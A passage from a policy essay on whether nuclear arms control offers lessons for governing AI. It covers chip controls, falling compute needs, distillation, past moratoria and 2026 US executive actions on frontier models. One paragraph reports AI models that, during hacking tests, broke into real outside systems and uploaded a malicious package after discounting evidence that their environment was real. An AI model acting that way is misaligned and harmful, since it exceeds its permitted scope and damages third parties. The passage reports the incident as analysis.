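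Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, add that no clear line separates civil from military AI. An AI system that helps a business write mass emails can just as easily write disinformation. By contrast, a country can run a power reactor without enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium, and the United States has built its nuclear cooperation agreements around this distinction. The nuclear line is blurrier than they suggest, because enrichment is dual-use, but an inspector can still measure which side of it a sample is on. No measurement of a chip, or of the compute a model used, could show whether an AI system's use is civil or military.

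Klyman and Piliero, who do not oppose controlling chips, accept that few countries can make the most powerful ones and that restrictions could limit who builds cutting-edge models. But they consider it next to impossible to prevent misuse of the models, or to stop them from spreading, once they exist. Sastry and colleagues concede nearly the same about published weights, so the two sides disagree more about how much chip control would achieve than about chips themselves.

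Hatz's defence of nuclear comparisons, that policymakers benefit from knowing why a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI if it would, applies here too. Interest in chips arose partly in this way, when researchers saw how hard it would be to inspect software and turned to the hardware it needs. Hickey (2024), one of the works in the review, partly answers Klyman and Piliero. Drawing on a 1987 treaty that banned a class of American and Soviet missiles, it argues that developers should make permitted and restricted AI systems easier to tell apart, so that inspectors can check for restricted ones.

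This is a good defence of studying nuclear history, but it does not show that chip controls would work. The sample also favours the conclusion that the nuclear case is useful, because Hatz included only works that drew on the nuclear domain for insights into AI and made recommendations.

### The amount of compute keeps falling

The objection about algorithms depends partly on how much compute AI developers need. Sastry and colleagues write that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls every year, while the compute needed to build the best model at any given time has tended to rise.

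*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) measured the first trend, estimating that algorithms were becoming about six times more efficient each year. Most AI tests become too easy within a few years, which makes old and new models hard to compare, so the paper based its estimate on a single scale of model capability and test difficulty that combined many tests.

If a capability takes 10^26 operations to train today and the requirement falls sixfold each year, it will take 10^26 ÷ 6², or about 2.8 × 10^24, after two years. The table converts these requirements into numbers of Nvidia H100 chips, assuming that training takes 100 days and that chips do not improve. It uses figures from Sastry and colleagues, who assume that an H100 runs at 30 percent of its peak speed of 990 trillion operations per second.

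| | Today | After two years | After four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations needed | 10^26 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 7.7 × 10^22 |
| H100 chips needed for 100 days | About 39,000 | About 1,100 | About 30 |
| Power for those chips | About 50 megawatts | About 1.4 megawatts | About 40 kilowatts |
| Uranium-235 in one significant quantity | 25 kg | 25 kg | 25 kg |

A satellite could find the first of these sites but not the last, which would fit in a small room. The sixfold annual reduction may not continue for four years, but even a threefold annual reduction would cut the requirement 81-fold in that time. The amount of fissile material needed for a bomb does not fall in this way.

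Epoch AI estimated in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) that the computing power of newly sold AI chips was also growing, by about 2.5-fold a year. If the compute needed for a fixed capability also falls sixfold each year, each year's chips could train 15 times as many models of that capability as the previous year's. A smuggling route that diverted a constant one percent of chips would therefore become more dangerous every year.

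Chips are therefore a poor substitute for fissile material when it comes to controlling older capabilities. A government could keep lowering its threshold, but within a few years it would be regulating universities and ordinary businesses. Sastry and colleagues accept that controls on compute may determine when and to whom a capability spreads, but not whether it does. They want governments to use the delay to prepare defences, with the help of the more powerful models they can still regulate. Nuclear safeguards also give governments time, but the IAEA does not have to assume that every country will eventually have nuclear weapons.

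Controlling the frontier is more promising, because the leading developers still use enormous numbers of chips. But the threshold that governments have favoured no longer works well. In 2023 an American executive order required companies to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations, a level that no publicly known model had reached by early 2024. President Donald Trump's administration revoked the order in January 2025. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier.

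Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because progress depends on much more than the final training run. Developers need chips to test ideas, and Sastry and colleagues note that these experiments are one source of better algorithms. An inspectorate would therefore do better to track all the chips a developer holds than to count the operations behind a single model. That would also suit current methods, which can establish how many chips are in a building but not what they have computed.

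Tracking chips would not stop developers from taking knowledge from one another's models. In "distillation", a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, and so gains some of its abilities with much less compute. In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of doing this to American models on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Chip inspections would not help a company prevent distillation, because it has to watch how customers use its models. Even for the most advanced models, a government that relied on chip controls would also have to protect information, and that kind of control failed for encryption.

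## Whether governments agree on the danger, and who would govern

Governments can inspect chips, but someone has to want the inspections and have the authority to order them. Vermeer argues that nuclear governance rested on a consensus that security interests should drive decisions, and that AI had no comparable consensus in 2024. He also argues that states made the nuclear rules and gave private parties little say, whereas companies lead the development of AI.

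He attributes the consensus partly to fear. Analysts could describe how a war with hundreds or thousands of warheads would destroy both sides and cause a nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities cools the planet. The public had seen the victims of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the much larger thermonuclear tests, and accidents such as Chernobyl. He writes that scenarios of AI catastrophe lacked the same detail and rigor, and that AI may never inspire the same fear. He doubts that speculative or ambiguous risks can support a strong consensus.

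The dates do not fit this explanation very well. Governments concluded the NPT in 1968, but scientists proposed the nuclear winter hypothesis in the early 1980s, and the Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986. Both may have helped keep the rules in place, but they came too late to explain why governments adopted them.

### Cooperation on the Internet and on genetic engineering

Vermeer draws his more hopeful lessons about cooperation from two other technologies, one of which is the Internet. The American government paid for its early research and was one of its first customers. In the 1980s the National Science Foundation ran the main network and told its regional networks to look for commercial users. In 1995 it stopped funding the network and let private companies take over the infrastructure. Since then, open bodies such as the Internet Engineering Task Force have written the technical standards,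 mostly by circulating proposals for anyone to criticize.

Vermeer thinks this may be the best case for a partnership led by the private sector, but the government gave up some control. The task force once refused an American request to change its protocols so that officials could lawfully intercept communications. Officials later regained some of that control through the physical equipment that carries the traffic.

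The arrangement suited a technology that nobody considered dangerous at first. Vermeer links it to the "Collingridge dilemma": a new technology is easy to redesign while its harms are hard to foresee, but redesign is expensive by the time the harms are clear. AI is in a slightly better position because people have warned about its risks from the beginning. But Vermeer notes that openness offers no obvious way to deal with rivals who do not share that norm, and he suspects that international competition may be the greatest source of risk from AI.

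Genetic engineering looked dangerous from the start. In the early 1970s scientists learned to join DNA from different organisms, and some feared that modified microbes could escape and cause cancer. Many leading researchers stopped their experiments, and a scientific committee then asked colleagues worldwide to postpone certain types of experiment. Some scientists thought the pause was too cautious, but academic and industrial laboratories everywhere observed it. In 1975 about 140 people, including lawyers, journalists, officials and five Soviet scientists, met at Asilomar and agreed that the research should resume under specific restrictions. The United States adopted their recommendations in its guidelines the same year.

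The pattern did not hold for the editing of human embryos. By 2013 researchers had CRISPR-Cas9, a precise tool for editing genes, and some soon called for a moratorium on changes that children would inherit. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the birth of the first gene-edited babies. Other researchers had known about his work and had not stopped it. The work broke Chinese regulations, and a court later sentenced him to three years in prison. When scientists called for a global moratorium in 2019, many leading colleagues objected that it was unnecessary and unhelpful.

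Vermeer attributes the different outcomes to who was involved and what they were arguing about. He applies the same reasoning to AI, where a March 2023 open letter from the Future of Life Institute had called for a pause in the largest experiments.

| | Recombinant DNA, 1970s | Editing human embryos, from 2015 | AI pause letter, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main question | Laboratory safety | Safety and ethics | Whether the risks are serious, and which ones |
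| Who had to agree | A small field of researchers | A much larger group | Companies, researchers and governments |
| Commercial interests | Smaller | Significant | Very large |
| Result | Researchers observed the pause until they had rules | One scientist defied the guidelines; experts then split over a moratorium | Developers ignored it, including many signatories |

Vermeer concludes that an AI moratorium is unlikely to succeed without consensus on the risks it should address. The prediction is sound, but the consensus can be narrow. In the 1970s, genetic researchers paused their work before agreeing on rules, so they only had to agree that the danger deserved investigation. Agreement about risk is also not enough to make governance succeed. Vermeer writes that genetic researchers broadly agreed that their work carried meaningful risks even when they disagreed about how to address them,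 yet governance of embryo editing still failed. Money and the number of people involved probably mattered at least as much as agreement about risk.

A voluntary system is also vulnerable to defectors. Nearly all geneticists obeyed the norm in 2018, and the one who broke it harmed a few people at most. If AI is as dangerous as some of its developers fear, a single company could defeat the purpose of a pause by ignoring it.

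Vermeer acknowledges that an incident might change the outlook by making the public starkly aware of catastrophic risks. Even then, he thinks a pause might depend on trusted organizations that could respond to the alarm by producing guidelines. The National Academies and the World Health Organization did similar work for genetics by putting researchers' existing norms into words.

### Shared fear failed in 1946

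Nuclear history is a direct test of whether a frightening event leads governments to agree. The most ambitious plan for controlling the bomb came within a year of Hiroshima. In March 1946, a group that included Robert Oppenheimer gave the State Department the Acheson-Lilienthal Report. According to *You Need to Know About the Baruch Plan*, the group had concluded that ordinary inspection would not be enough. It proposed that an international agency take over the world's supply of uranium and thorium, from the mine onwards. The United States would give up its weapons once the controls were in place. Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented a version of the plan to the United Nations as a choice "between the quick and the dead".

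Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), whose history of the Baruch Plan Hatz reviews, blame the plan's failure on Cold War tensions, concern for sovereignty, excessive secrecy and American domestic politics. They also find that, between 1944 and 1951, the shock of the bomb led influential people to seriously discuss giving up a national monopoly, an idea that would normally have sounded naive.

RAND returned to the question a year after Vermeer's report, in *Insights from Nuclear History for AI Governance* (2025), by Boudreaux and colleagues. According to Hatz, they conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it saw the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance. That suspicion is easy to understand, because under the plan Moscow would have accepted controls while Washington still had the only bombs. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the NPT became possible only after the superpowers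 were vulnerable to each other and both stood to gain from keeping other countries from acquiring nuclear weapons. For AI, they expect no similar agreement until the major powers share an idea of what "AI stability" would mean and see a benefit in collective restraint.

This account explains the 22 years between the Baruch Plan and the treaty better than fear does. But mutual vulnerability is not enough to produce agreement either. The United States and Russia can still destroy each other, yet New START, which limited their strategic forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) describes nuclear-armed states as investing in deterrence rather than cooperation, and expresses doubt that anyone can rebuild the old treaties among three nuclear "peers".

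Röhrlich, a historian of the IAEA, raises a related objection in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, calling it "too simple" to say that Hiroshima and Nagasaki convinced world leaders to stop proliferation. Several people who shaped early nuclear policy thought they could not prevent the spread of weapons, and the first international nuclear authority took more than a decade to build. Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace proposal was also a bid for leadership and a way to turn public attention from bombs to power stations.

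Röhrlich adds that governments adopted the instruments they could agree on rather than the most foolproof ones. For example, the 1946 report called inspection inadequate without international ownership, but states later accepted inspection without it. An AI agreement will therefore probably be weaker after negotiation than the technical experts wanted. Röhrlich's account also supports trying to reach one, because the founders of the nuclear order were as uncertain about the future of their technology as policymakers are about AI.

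Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), also in Hatz's review, propose a form of mutual vulnerability for AI called "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which each power deters a rival's bid for superintelligence by threatening to attack the infrastructure behind it. A system that relies on such threats could destroy the means of checking anything else, as inspectors lost access to Iran's nuclear sites when Israel and the United States bombed them.

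Stafford and colleagues (2022) modelled races to develop risky technologies and found them particularly dangerous when the competitors are closely matched. They also found that investment in safety can increase the overall risk by encouraging developers to deploy less mature systems sooner. If both findings hold for AI, the conditions that made the NPT possible, including parity, could coincide with the most dangerous stage of the race.

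### Agreement about AI in 2026

The dangers of AI became less speculative in 2026. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic reviewed four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during hacking tests. Its staff had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error connected them to the Internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in these cases.

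These incidents supply some of the detail that Vermeer found missing, but they fall far short of showing that AI could end civilization. They resemble industrial near misses more than Hiroshima. They also did not produce agreement in Washington. On 14 September, five days after Anthropic's last disclosure, President Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026).

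Trump's position then moved several times, and by November he accepted that AI had dangers but not that they justified binding rules. The Washington Examiner reported that in early October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under the director of national intelligence. Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026) quoted him telling reporters in November "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China. Later that month, Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026) reported him telling foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

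His administration had acted much faster on a narrower threat. In April Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had powerful hacking abilities, which prompted the executive order on AI that Trump signed in June, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. A capability that an enemy could use soon was enough to make officials act, without a public trauma or a theory of human extinction. Vermeer may therefore be right that vague risks do not produce consensus, but may overestimate how much horror governments need before they act.

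AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* notes that Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in late 2024 that AI should never have the authority to launch nuclear weapons. Boudreaux and colleagues' theory easily explains this agreement, since an accidental launch would threaten both countries and neither gave up a lead by agreeing. Perry World House thinks the overlap between AI and nuclear weapons may offer more room for cooperation than other parts of either field.

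The United States and China are competing on AI in general. The National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, describes the United States as publicly committed to winning an economic and technological race. In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, put forward a global action plan for AI governance and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) reports that a year later Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in talks with the Americans. That dispute is about who may catch up, as was the Soviet complaint in 1946.

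American laboratories have a clear lead, according to the Center for American Progress. A limit on further progress would preserve that lead, so a proposal from Washington or OpenAI would invite the suspicion that defeated the Baruch Plan. Smaller steps need trust too. Ding (2024), also in Hatz's review, studied American cooperation with Moscow and Beijing on nuclear safety. It found that complex safety technologies were hard to share without close technical contact, which risks exposing sensitive information. An AI company that explained its safeguards to a foreign rival would run a similar risk.

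### Who governed the AI companies in 2026

By 2026, the American government was deciding who could use some of the most capable models, so Vermeer's contrast between nuclear states and AI companies seems weaker than it did in 2024.

Trump's order of 2 June created a "voluntary framework" under which companies would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft. Trump cancelled a signing ceremony after phone calls from technology leaders, who reportedly objected that the order would slow American companies in the race with China, according to Lawfare. The final text rules out mandatory licensing. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* treated the order as a win for those who want AI to develop quickly.

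The order also assigned the National Security Agency to run classified tests to determine which models the order covers. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a law firm's analysis, called this choice significant because it puts an intelligence agency in charge of evaluating commercial products. The analysis also warned that voluntary terms could become expectations.

They hardened within days. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and to Fable 5, its publicly accessible version. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the measure as a chaotic ban on use by foreigners, but Anthropic responded by withdrawing the models from everyone until 1 July. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that the company said it did not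 think such a process should become "the long-term default". Officials approved a broad launch in July.

Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a de facto licensing system. The White House disputes this. According to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), an official told CNBC that the government does not approve private companies' releases, but two people familiar with the matter said it was choosing who received early access. Conner is a critic of the administration, but the sequence of events supports him, because OpenAI had little reason to treat a request as optional after seeing what happened to Anthropic.

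The government's legal authority is weaker than its practical power. Just Security argues that courts would quickly block a mandatory permit system that had no plausible basis in statute, and the June order cites no such basis. Export controls let the Commerce Department act under authority it already claimed. The government had earlier used them on encryption to protect the National Security Agency's intelligence gathering.

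This is state control, but it has little in common with reactor licensing, where a power company can read the safety rules before it applies. The AI framework was still unpublished in October, and Conner lists which models it covers as an open question. According to PYMNTS, Saif Khan, a former Biden adviser, called the process "opaque, almost vibes-based" and said the administration had not hired the experts it needed. Conner's main worry is favouritism, which is hard to detect without published criteria.

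The controls also came late, at release, when a company had already trained the model and could use it internally. Anthropic's four break-ins happened during testing, so a review of what reaches customers would not by itself have prevented them. A nuclear regulator, by contrast, must approve a reactor before it operates.

Vermeer wants an IAEA for AI to offer countries a bargain in which they share the benefits of AI without building their own. The withdrawal of Anthropic's models also damaged that bargain. In June, foreign users lost two leading models because of a decision in Washington that they had no part in, so any government considering the bargain now has a reason to want its own supply. Conner asks whether the unpublished framework even allows American companies to share models with foreign governments.

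Companies might try to govern themselves, as the geneticists did, but competition law is an obstacle. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement. The Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work didn't need to wait for one.

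The allegation may fail, since supporting a slowdown in public is different from agreeing to one. An actual pause would still carry legal risk. Most of the antitrust experts who answered the US Chamber of Commerce for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance could make it safer for companies to compare test results, but a joint halt would be much harder to accommodate because it would restrict what rival companies sell. The companies would probably need the government's permission to attempt what the scientists of the 1970s did on their own.
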